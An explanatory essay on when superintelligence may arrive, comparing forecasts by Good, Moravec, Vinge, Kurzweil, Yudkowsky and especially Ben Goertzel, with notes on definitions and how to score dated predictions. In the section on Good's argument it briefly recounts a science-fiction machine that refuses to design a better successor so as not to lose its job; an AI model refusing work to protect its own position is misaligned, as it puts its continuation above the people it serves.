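# When will superintelligence arrive? The estimates of Ben Goertzel, Nick Bostrom and other researchers

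## What the estimates are estimates of

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and most people who use the word today mean a machine. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since at least 1959, when the British mathematician I. J. Good thought a useful artificial brain was about twenty years away. Later guesses range from a few years to several centuries.

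The estimates vary partly because forecasters disagree about the technology, and partly because they are often predicting different events and report their dates in forms that are hard to compare.

Ben Goertzel is an American computer scientist with a doctorate in mathematics who works on building machines with general intelligence. He founded SingularityNET, a project that distributes artificial intelligence (AI) over blockchains, and is a leading developer of OpenCog, a software framework for general-purpose AI. Other writers attribute to him an estimate of 2020 to 2040. Bostrom, who worked for many years at Oxford, wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about how a superintelligent machine might come about and whether people could control it. He gives probabilities for when it will arrive rather than a specific year.

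### Five terms, several events

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though forecasters define the exact threshold differently. Expert surveys usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning roughly human-level AI, and their definitions also vary. A 1972 survey, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in a history of AI forecasts, asked 67 British and American computer scientists about computing systems with the intelligence of an adult human. A survey fifty years later asked about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that is as intelligent as an adult but costs more to run than a human worker's salary would meet the 1972 definition but not the later one, so people with the same expectations about AI could give different dates in the two surveys.

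Superintelligence is a higher bar. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it would be made of, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain, such as hold a real-time conversation.

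The estimated date may depend on whether speed alone counts as superintelligence. Bostrom used "weak superintelligence" for a mind with about the abilities of a human brain that runs much faster. By that standard, a human-level machine needs only a few hardware upgrades to qualify. If the machine has to think better as well as faster, the date may be a good deal later. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the same distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight.

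An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in machine intelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI system is better at making the next improvement. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events that begins with human-level AI and leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. "The date of the intelligence explosion" could therefore mean when the chain starts or when it ends. Writers call the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

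The singularity is the point at which technological change, usually driven by superintelligence, becomes too fast or strange for people to foresee. The definition depends on what people can predict rather than what a machine can do. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. But he also quoted an older use of the word, from a 1950s conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that seems to have been about ordinary technical progress. Some people still use the word in this looser sense. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, and he saw no single tipping point in it. Someone could agree with him and still expect superintelligence to be years away.

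The definitions don't require AGI, the explosion, superintelligence and the singularity to happen in that order. Vinge listed routes to superhuman intelligence that skip human-level AI, including computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that building on human minds was very likely easier than pure AI. AGI could also arrive without an explosion following, if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Forecasts of AGI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2100 might then both be right. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) estimated separate dates for six milestones, from a very general theory of problem solving to machines with capacities well beyond those of a single human.

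### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument behind the intelligence explosion goes back to Good (1965), who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Bostrom's later definition of superintelligence is similar but slightly less strict, since it uses "practically every" instead of "all".

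Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

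Good considered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

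That reply affects how many dates a forecast needs. If superhuman ability requires only twice the resources that human ability does, the two arrive almost together and one date is enough. A forecaster who doubts this needs to give a separate date for each.

The first step of Good's argument follows almost automatically from the definition, because a machine that is better than every engineer at engineering can design a better machine than the engineers did. An explosion also requires that the later steps not shrink or take longer and longer, and Good gave no rate for either. In a note to an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". In the same essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

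The argument also doesn't contain a date. It describes what happens after the first ultraintelligent machine exists, so a person could accept every step and still not expect that machine until the year 3000. In a separate set of conclusions, which he labelled as primarily his own opinions, Good judged it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

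The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. This counts against Good, but less than it may seem to, because "more probable than not" allows almost an even chance of failure. Someone who makes many such predictions should expect a fair number to be wrong.

### The forms a date can take

A forecaster can give a single year, a range, or a median estimate (the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not). A forecaster can also give the probability of arrival by a chosen year, as Bostrom did in 2008 when he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Any of these forecasts can be conditional, applying only if a stated condition is met, such as ample funding or no pause in research.

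Good gave his estimates, which Muehlhauser collected, in several forms. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until roughly 1972 to 1989, if it came within a century at all. In the 1962 essay he offered a single year, 1978, "for what it is worth". He then gave a probability of more than half by the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004, though the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) says only "within a few decades".

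Good probably hadn't lost confidence when his 1965 paper said "within the twentieth century", three years after he published an estimate of 1978. He finished the paper's first draft in April 1963, soon after the essay that named 1978, and someone whose best guess is 1978 can also think the odds by 2000 are better than even. Muehlhauser takes the 1970 figure, which has a midpoint of 1994, as a step back. It is a step back from 1978, but not necessarily from the 1965 sentence, because that midpoint still implies better than even odds by 2000.

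An invented forecaster makes the point more exactly. Suppose that in 2020 Anna divided up her belief about when superintelligence would arrive as follows.

| Arrival | Anna's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 13% | 23% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 15% | 38% |
| 2035 to 2040 | 12% | 50% |
| 2041 to 2060 | 30% | 80% |
| After 2060, or never | 20% | 100% |

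Suppose also that the likeliest single year, in her view, is 2030, with a probability of 4%.

A journalist who asks for her best guess can print "2030". This is accurate, and Anna is 96% sure that it is wrong. She also thinks it much more likely that the machine comes after 2030, or never, than that it comes by then. A second journalist asks for a range and prints "2025 to 2060", which holds 70% of her probability. A third asks when the odds become even and prints "half by 2040". Anna has not changed her mind between interviews, but someone who saw the three reports without her name on them would think that three people disagreed. (Her average date, which might seem the fair compromise, doesn't exist. Some of her probability sits on "never", and never has no year.)

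Adding a condition to a forecast can also change its date. Suppose Anna gives a 20% chance to a lasting worldwide ban that keeps superintelligence from arriving by 2040. All her probability of arrival by then lies in the other 80%. If she spreads the probability in the 2035 to 2040 row evenly, her running total is about 40% by the end of 2035. That is half of 80%, so she can truthfully say "half by 2035, if there is no ban". A headline that leaves out the condition makes her estimate look five years earlier than it is.

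A bare range is the hardest of these reports to score. If superintelligence arrives in 2065, how badly Anna's "2025 to 2060" failed depends on how sure she was that the range would contain the date. If she had been 95% sure, she made a serious mistake. She was in fact 70% sure, so she expected to miss about three times in ten. A reader can't tell from the printed range which she meant. A hit would be just as hard to judge, since anyone can secure one by making the range wider. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but he did not say how surprised.

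A probability by a given year is easier to score. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Anna gave a 10% chance of arrival before 2025. It didn't happen, so her score is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. A forecaster who had said 60% would get 0.36. The median is less useful under this rule, because Anna's 50% by 2040 will score 0.25 whatever happens. That estimate alone can't show whether she forecasts better or worse than a coin flip, but the other rows of her table can.

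Surveys have a similar problem. In the 1972 survey, 27% of respondents expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it later. Muehlhauser notes that nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so someone who chose 20 to 50 years could have been nearly certain or could have just thought the other two answers were less likely. The 27% is a share of people and can't be read as a 27% chance of human-level intelligence by 1992.

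John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave the widest range in Muehlhauser's collection. He told a reporter in 1977 that he believed it would take "five to 500 years", which means between 1982 and 2477.

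## Dates drawn from computing trends: Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

McCarthy thought that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, and nobody can predict when theoretical breakthroughs will come. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom McCarthy advised in the 1970s, recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) trying to make a computer see in three dimensions and finding it hopelessly slow even for that. He concluded that the field mainly lacked computing power. The price of computing power had been falling steadily, so forecasters could extend the trend to estimate a date.

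The calculation uses three numbers: the computing power of a human brain (B), the computing power that a given sum of money buys today (C), and the time in years that C takes to double (d). A machine at that price matches the brain after d × log₂(B/C) years. If B is 1,000 times C and C doubles every 18 months, that takes about ten doublings, or 15 years.

The predicted date depends on the logarithm of B, the brain's computing power, so a forecaster who underestimates B by a factor of 1,000 is wrong by only 15 years. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because nobody knows B well.

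### Moravec's brain and the year 2010

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated B from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. He reckoned that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

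Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. With its specialized chips, Deep Blue had the equivalent of about one thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the numbers agree. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check is weak.

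In 1974 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations per second by counting switching events. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion. By the formula above, this hundredfold increase delays the predicted date by about ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

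Many people credit Moravec with predicting humanlike machines by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) has an imaginary Moravec make this prediction in a dialogue about the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Readers who went back to the book disputed this in the comments, and one quoted the passage that seems to be the source. The passage is a forecast about hardware, in which Moravec estimated that such a machine would need ten trillion operations per second. He expected that, if the trend held, a machine of that power would cost $10 million before 2010 and only $1,000 by 2030. In the book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book came out, he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

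The two hardware dates are twenty years apart because a 10,000-fold fall in price, from $10 million to $1,000, takes about thirteen doublings. The date therefore depends more on who is paying than on how powerful the brain is. Moravec's early dates assumed a rich buyer. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could assemble the hardware in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on funding at that scale and hoped for the sort of money that went to weapons laboratories, which moved the date to about 2000. By 1998 he was asking why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. He therefore waited for the $1,000 version, which he expected in the 2020s.

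### Vinge's window

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superintelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that also rested largely on hardware. *The Coming Technological Singularity* mentions an August 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. That estimate implies a match between 2002 and 2032, close to Vinge's range.

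One minority at the workshop thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the first gap would close in 2007 and the second in about 2042. Vinge did not think the trend would last long enough to close the second. If the gap was that large, he wrote, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer automate the design of such complicated chips, and nothing would ever "wake up".

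Vinge's range of dates is a little narrow for his own argument. He expected the software to be tricky to develop, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, a forecaster who expects a further delay shouldn't be very surprised if such machines arrive in 2035.

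Vinge didn't change his dates, though. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), part of a June 2008 special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives his view as "no later than 2030", which is firmer than saying he would be surprised by a later date. In his own article for the report, Vinge tied the hardware trend to demand, which he expected to last as long as programmers found uses for faster chips. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept the original window but described a singularity within it as the most likely outcome that was not a catastrophe. He also noted that the largest computers had reached a quadrillion operations per second and that the hardware part of Moravec's forecast still seemed to be on track.

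### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later worked at Google, gave the best-known date. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he set the singularity at 2045 and said the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, reconstructs how his book *The Singularity is Near* reaches that date.

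Kurzweil starts with 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Rounding the world's population to ten billion gives 10²⁶ for humanity. He then calculates how much new computing power the world will build in a year by dividing annual spending by $1,000 and multiplying by the computing power $1,000 buys. The table holds spending at a trillion dollars a year and uses the low end of his range for the early 2030s.

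| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Number of $1,000 purchases in a year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New computing power built in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Computing power of all living people | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Machines compared with people | Equal | A billion times greater |

In the early 2030s, the world adds computing power equivalent to the whole human race every year. Kurzweil doesn't count this as the singularity, because he thinks the change is not yet profound enough. He sets the threshold at a billion times that amount. AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason for choosing a billion. This seems to me to understate the problem, since the date depends heavily on the threshold. At the rate in the table, a threshold of a million would move the singularity to about 2041, and a threshold of one to the early 2030s.

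The growth rate is also steep. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings in thirteen or fourteen years, or one every five to six months. Kurzweil put the doubling time in 2005 at about a year, and at that pace this billionfold increase would take thirty years and end in the 2060s. It can finish by 2045 only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, as he expected.

Kurzweil's 2029 date is for human-level AI, which he tests by whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test). He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing by 2020 and researchers to have effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. Together these would give human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him still giving separate dates, 2029 for a valid Turing test and 2045 for people multiplying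 their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates but changed the multiplication of intelligence predicted for 2045 to a millionfold. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reported that he stood by 2029 for human-level AI. In the publisher's description of the book, AI passes human level by the end of the decade, becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, and connects directly to human brains by 2045. Kurzweil's date for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is therefore in the 2030s, although people often quote 2045.

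### An exact year from a simple model

In 1996, as a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, calculated that the singularity would come in 2021. In his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he considered what happens when AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. The essay is one of about a dozen forecasts in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* that are based partly on hardware trends.

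Suppose each doubling of computing speed takes two years of work by minds running at human speed. Once machines as intelligent as people take over the work, the first doubling still takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. A singularity in 2021 therefore implies human-equivalent machines in 2017.

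The result depends on the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each one needs one and a half times as much as the last, the total is eight years instead of four. If each needs twice as much, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. Yudkowsky could not tell from the hardware records of 1996 which of these was right, because people had done all the research up to then.

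Kurzweil's model doesn't have this runaway. Yudkowsky recalls asking him at a talk in about 2004 how the same curve could continue for decades after human-equivalent AI, when the machines could spend thousands of years of thought on better chips. Kurzweil answered that the machines' faster research was what would keep the curve on track. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and he has since given up this way of forecasting, including his own early attempts.

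### Whether hardware brings the software with it

The usual objection is that a computer as powerful as a brain doesn't think unless someone has written the program. The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough and has called software the more critical part.

Yudkowsky makes the objection more precise. The computing power that AI requires falls as researchers learn more about how to build it. AI arrives when the available power, which is rising, meets the required power, and forecasters can plot only the available power. The brain gives them a single data point, the amount of computing evolution used for a design very different from a computer's. He compares this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year in which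 computers could draw 20 watts.

Kurzweil replies that studying the brain will supply the software. By his account in 2005, the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year, and researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. AI Impacts points out that he never converts this progress into years, so his argument doesn't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought Kurzweil was wrong about how fast brain science advances. Neuroscientists in the 2008 report also had doubts, and Steven Rose suspected that much of the brain's computing happens above and below the level of single neurons.

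Moravec replied with an argument that doesn't depend on brain scans. He argued that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines, partly because faster machines allow different methods. The best vision programs were hand-crafted when machines ran a million instructions per second, but programs that learned from examples did better once machines reached a hundred million. The same change happened in programs for reading printed text.

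Chess gives some evidence on both sides. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with the modern program Stockfish. Modern software would have won that championship with about one fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. By that measure hardware looks much more important, but no practical amount of it would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. More computing power improves a given method only up to a point, and further progress then requires a new method.

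Moravec's reply has held up better than Kurzweil's. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from training large neural networks on very large computers, and nobody has a working model of the whole human brain. This doesn't justify the dates, because the computing trend doesn't show how long the search for a method will take. Some forecasters have allowed for this search separately. In AI Impacts' list, Waltz (1988) expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought the AI might take another twenty years. Sutton (2015) gave a 50% chance that software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware, and so a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

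### The dates in late 2026

| Forecast | Date | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988): a $10 million computer matches the brain | Before 2010 | Came true |
| Kurzweil (2005): $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing | 2020 | Passed |
| Yudkowsky (1996): singularity | 2021 | Passed |
| Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
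| Moravec (1988): robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005): singularity | 2045 | Open |

The supercomputer Moravec had predicted for 2010 came early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations per second. No humanlike machine followed by 2010, or for years afterwards. This is good evidence that humanlike machines don't necessarily arrive when the hardware is powerful enough, but weaker evidence against Moravec, who by then had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and expected such machines only once the hardware was cheap. Cheap hardware may come later than he predicted, since computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than he and Kurzweil expected.

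Vinge's window closes in about four years, and Kurzweil's first date is about three years away. Kurzweil's prediction may be easier to settle, because he has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

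## Ben Goertzel: 2020 to 2040, and sooner with enough effort

Kurzweil bases his dates on a trend that he expects to continue whichever research group is ahead. Goertzel thinks the date depends much more on what people decide to fund. In some of his forecasts, he estimates how long a singularity would take if people made a serious effort to bring it about.

### Where the range might come from

No first-hand statement of "2020 to 2040" has been found. It is also unclear which event the range refers to, because Goertzel has given separate estimates for AGI and the singularity.

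A 2017 report took a range of 2020 to 2100 for the singularity from Goertzel's website. The range begins in the right year but ends sixty years too late. He could have written the estimate at any point in the two decades before the report, because he has had the site since 1995, rarely updates it, and warns visitors not to "assume anything on here is current".

An estimate from 2020 fits the range of 2020 to 2040 better. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) quotes Goertzel's interview with Kathleen Walch, an analyst at Cognilytica, for Forbes. He thought human-level AGI was five to twenty years away, which means 2025 to 2040, and that superhuman AGI would follow less than three years later. Shortening this to "within twenty years" and counting from the interview would give 2020 to 2040.

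If the range did start that way, it is a range for human-level AGI, and the matching range for superintelligence would run to about 2043. This is only a guess, and it would be wrong if anyone attributed the range to Goertzel before July 2020.

### A problem of design

As a boy, Goertzel thought superhuman machines might be so far off that he should build a spacecraft, travel at close to the speed of light and come back in a million years. In *Ben Goertzel* (2020), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalls changing his mind after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and formal systems by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. If Hofstadter was right, building a mind meant working out the right program and typing it in.

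He puts so much weight on effort because he thinks AI needs a program, and programmers can be hired to write one. Researchers would mostly have to wait if AI instead needed cheaper chips, as Moravec thought.

Goertzel soon found that the program would be hard to write. In the early 1980s he tried to build AI on an Atari 400 with 16 kilobytes of memory, and programs that looked as if they should work didn't. He told Liron Shapira in a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that the experience showed him how little people understand about how they solve problems themselves.

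*This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (Robitzski, 2018) collected forecasts from a conference in Prague, where Goertzel said that AGI probably needs no fundamentally new algorithms. He thought researchers already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them differently.

OpenCog is his attempt to connect them. It combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with a system that reasons in explicit logical steps and attaches a probability to each conclusion. If the question is about a photograph, for example, the neural network might pick out the objects and the logical part might use stored knowledge about them to work out the answer. Goertzel (2019) was also trying to get the system to learn from its past reasoning which kinds of step tend to succeed. He called this kind of learning one of the keys to human-level AGI, and he wanted AGI systems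 to be able to reason about their own code.

He has long thought that neural networks alone would not be enough. In January 2016, after a DeepMind program had beaten the European champion at the board game Go, he guessed that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) accounted for about 15% of human-like cognition. He pointed out that the Go program itself combined deep learning with a search through possible moves. He also thought that Go, as a strictly limited domain, was far simpler than everyday life.

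He takes a similar view of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he said in March 2024 that LLMs won't lead to AGI by themselves, because they show knowledge without genuine understanding. They could still be one component of a larger system. He is building such a system, OpenCog Hyperon, which connects different kinds of AI that each supply some part of human cognition. IFLScience's *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* quotes him as saying that Hyperon should add deeper creativity and better multi-step reasoning to LLMs.

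Part of this list is already out of date. Systems built around LLMs have become much better at long chains of reasoning since 2024, and they did it without Hyperon. The claim about genuine understanding is harder to check because it doesn't specify a task that a system without understanding would fail, so Goertzel could still say an LLM didn't really understand even if it passed every test anyone proposed.

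### Ten years, if people try

In a 2006 talk, and again in a 2010 essay, Goertzel said that a singularity could come within ten years "if we really, really try". He was estimating how long the work would take once that effort began. If nobody made that effort, the lack of a singularity by 2016 or 2020 doesn't show that his estimate was wrong.

Goertzel regarded Kurzweil's 2045 as the most likely date if current trends continued, and his own ten years as what a funded, concerted effort could achieve. The two men could therefore agree about what will happen by default, but Goertzel also claims that people could bring the date forward by decades if they wanted to.

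The comparison with 2045 probably overstates how much time could be saved, because Kurzweil's date is for merging with machines rather than for superintelligence. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, the writer Calum Chace discusses Goertzel's forecast and takes "singularity" to mean the time when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, which Kurzweil expects soon after 2029. If Goertzel meant this too, an effort that began in 2010 and succeeded on schedule would have saved roughly ten years rather than twenty-five.

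Someone can also believe the ten-year estimate and still bet heavily against a singularity within ten years. Suppose that in 2010 a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the world makes the effort. If it does, she thinks a singularity by 2020 is 70% likely, and if it doesn't, 1% likely. Her overall probability is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.01, which is between 4% and 5%. (These numbers are invented. Goertzel's claim needs only the 70% to be fairly high.)

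Goertzel wanted the money to go to several small teams. One reason to spread it is that nobody knows which design will work. If ten teams try ten different designs, and each has a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. This assumes the teams would fail for unrelated reasons. If they all lack the same crucial idea, ten teams are hardly more likely to succeed than one.

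Goertzel's blog posts from 2015 suggest that he expected larger organisations to take over after a small team had succeeded. He pointed to self-driving cars, where the US defence research agency DARPA ran driving competitions, and Google and the car companies took over once the technology looked mature enough. He hoped that OpenAI, which had just started with a promise of a billion dollars, could similarly pay to scale up a small open-source project such as OpenCog once it had exciting results. If this is right, the early stage might be fairly cheap.

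He has also given reasons why a singularity could come much later, including war, political hostility to the technology, and unforeseen scientific obstacles. War and hostility mostly threaten the effort, and the ten-year forecast already assumes that they won't disrupt it. An unforeseen obstacle is more of a problem for his forecast, because it could stop even a fully funded effort.

In 2024 he said that he could be wrong, and that AGI might, for example, need a quantum computer with a million qubits "or something" (a qubit is the basic unit of information in a quantum computer). In 2020 he had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he didn't think quantum computing was critical to AGI. If he takes the possibility seriously, the range of 2020 to 2100 on his website reflects his uncertainty better than any of the shorter ranges he gave later.

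### The AGI dates since 2018

From 2018 on, most of the Goertzel estimates that journalists and interviewers report are for AGI, and most no longer depend on a special effort.

| Stated | Event | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Singularity | Within ten years, if people really try | By 2016 |
| 2010 | Singularity | Within ten years, if people really try | By 2020 |
| On his website, reported in 2017 | Singularity | 2020 to 2100 | 2020 to 2100 |
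| 2018 | Human-level AI | Less than ten years | By 2028 |
| 2020 | Human-level AGI | Five to twenty years | 2025 to 2040 |
| 2020 | Human-level AGI from his own project | Five to seven years, with reasonable funding | 2025 to 2027 |
| 2023 | AGI | Three to seven years | 2026 to 2030 |
| 2024 | Human-level AGI | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | 2027 to 2032 |
| 2026 | AGI | About 2029 | 2029 |

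Goertzel gave the 2018 estimate at the Prague conference. In a round of guesses on the last day, held mostly for fun, he also named 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and said he would delay human-level AI until then so he could have a great party. Another speaker answered "between 20 and 2,000 years". The birthday is two months away, but the guess shouldn't be used to judge his forecasting.

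The 2023 figure is from the page for a SuperDataScience podcast episode, *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023). Goertzel told the interviewer John Koetsier that AGI was three to eight years away, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, shortly before the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City, and repeated the estimate in his closing remarks there on 1 March 2024. The 2029 date in the last row is from the chapter headings of his debate with Shapira.

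Since 2018, Goertzel has mostly kept his forecast for human-level AI in the late 2020s, so the expected wait has become shorter. In 2018 he expected it in less than ten years, and in 2026 he expects it in about three. The main exception is 2020, when he allowed for a wait until 2040. The common complaint that AI is always forecast to be the same number of years away fits only his statements of 2006 and 2010. Those estimated how long the work would take, and such an estimate should stay the same as the years pass.

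If AGI arrives in 2029, Goertzel's 2018 estimate will have been about a year too early. His 2023 and 2024 estimates will have been right, and so will the fifteen-year range from 2020, though such a broad range deserves less credit. The forecast for his own project will have missed its dates, unless he says the project never had reasonable funding.

The missing condition is a change in his position. In 2010 he thought the world was on a slow path and would need a special effort to leave it. In 2020 he told Fridman that a singularity would certainly come before a Mars colony could support itself, and possibly before one was operating at all. His reason was that each step from narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) toward AGI is worth a lot of money, while a Mars colony wouldn't make money for a long time. If companies will make the effort for profit, they don't need to be persuaded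 to do it.

Goertzel's agreement with Kurzweil on 2029 adds less support for the date than an independent forecast would, because he relies partly on Kurzweil's modelling. According to Live Science, he cited that modelling in Panama, along with the recent improvement of LLMs and his own work on Hyperon.

His wording in Panama was also more careful than most accounts of it. He said that nobody has solid knowledge of when AGI will come, and that three to eight years seemed "quite plausible" to him. People use that phrase whether they think something is 30% or 80% likely. He named 2029 and 2030 as the most likely years but, as with Anna's 2030, that doesn't make either his median estimate.

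### Headlines about superintelligence in 2027

Several news sites turned the date Goertzel gave for AGI in Panama into a date for superintelligence. Al-Sibai quotes him correctly on human-level AGI, but under the title *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. IFLScience's headline paired superintelligent AI with the year 2029. A post on a sceptics' site, The NESS (2024), reported that he expected AGI and a singularity with superintelligent AGI within three to eight years, and called this much too optimistic.

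In 2024, Goertzel said that AGI could come as early as 2027 and that a radically superhuman AGI could follow within a few years. If "a few" means three, his most likely dates for superintelligence were 2032 or 2033. A headline of "superintelligence by 2027" is five or six years earlier because it gives his earliest date for AGI as the date for superintelligence.

Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions. Live Science uses "singularity" to mean the arrival of AGI, and in that sense the singularity in its headline could come in 2027. Goertzel loosely defined superintelligence as an AI with the cognitive and computing power of all human civilization combined. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition, by being far better than any individual person, well before it met Goertzel's.

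The headlines are closer to what he says now. According to the chapter headings of the 2026 debate, superintelligence will come only months after AGI, which would mean 2029 or 2030.

### Whether the ten-year forecast failed

Ten years after the 2010 essay there was no singularity. The explanation, in Chace's words, is that as a species "we haven't really tried, and therefore it hasn't happened".

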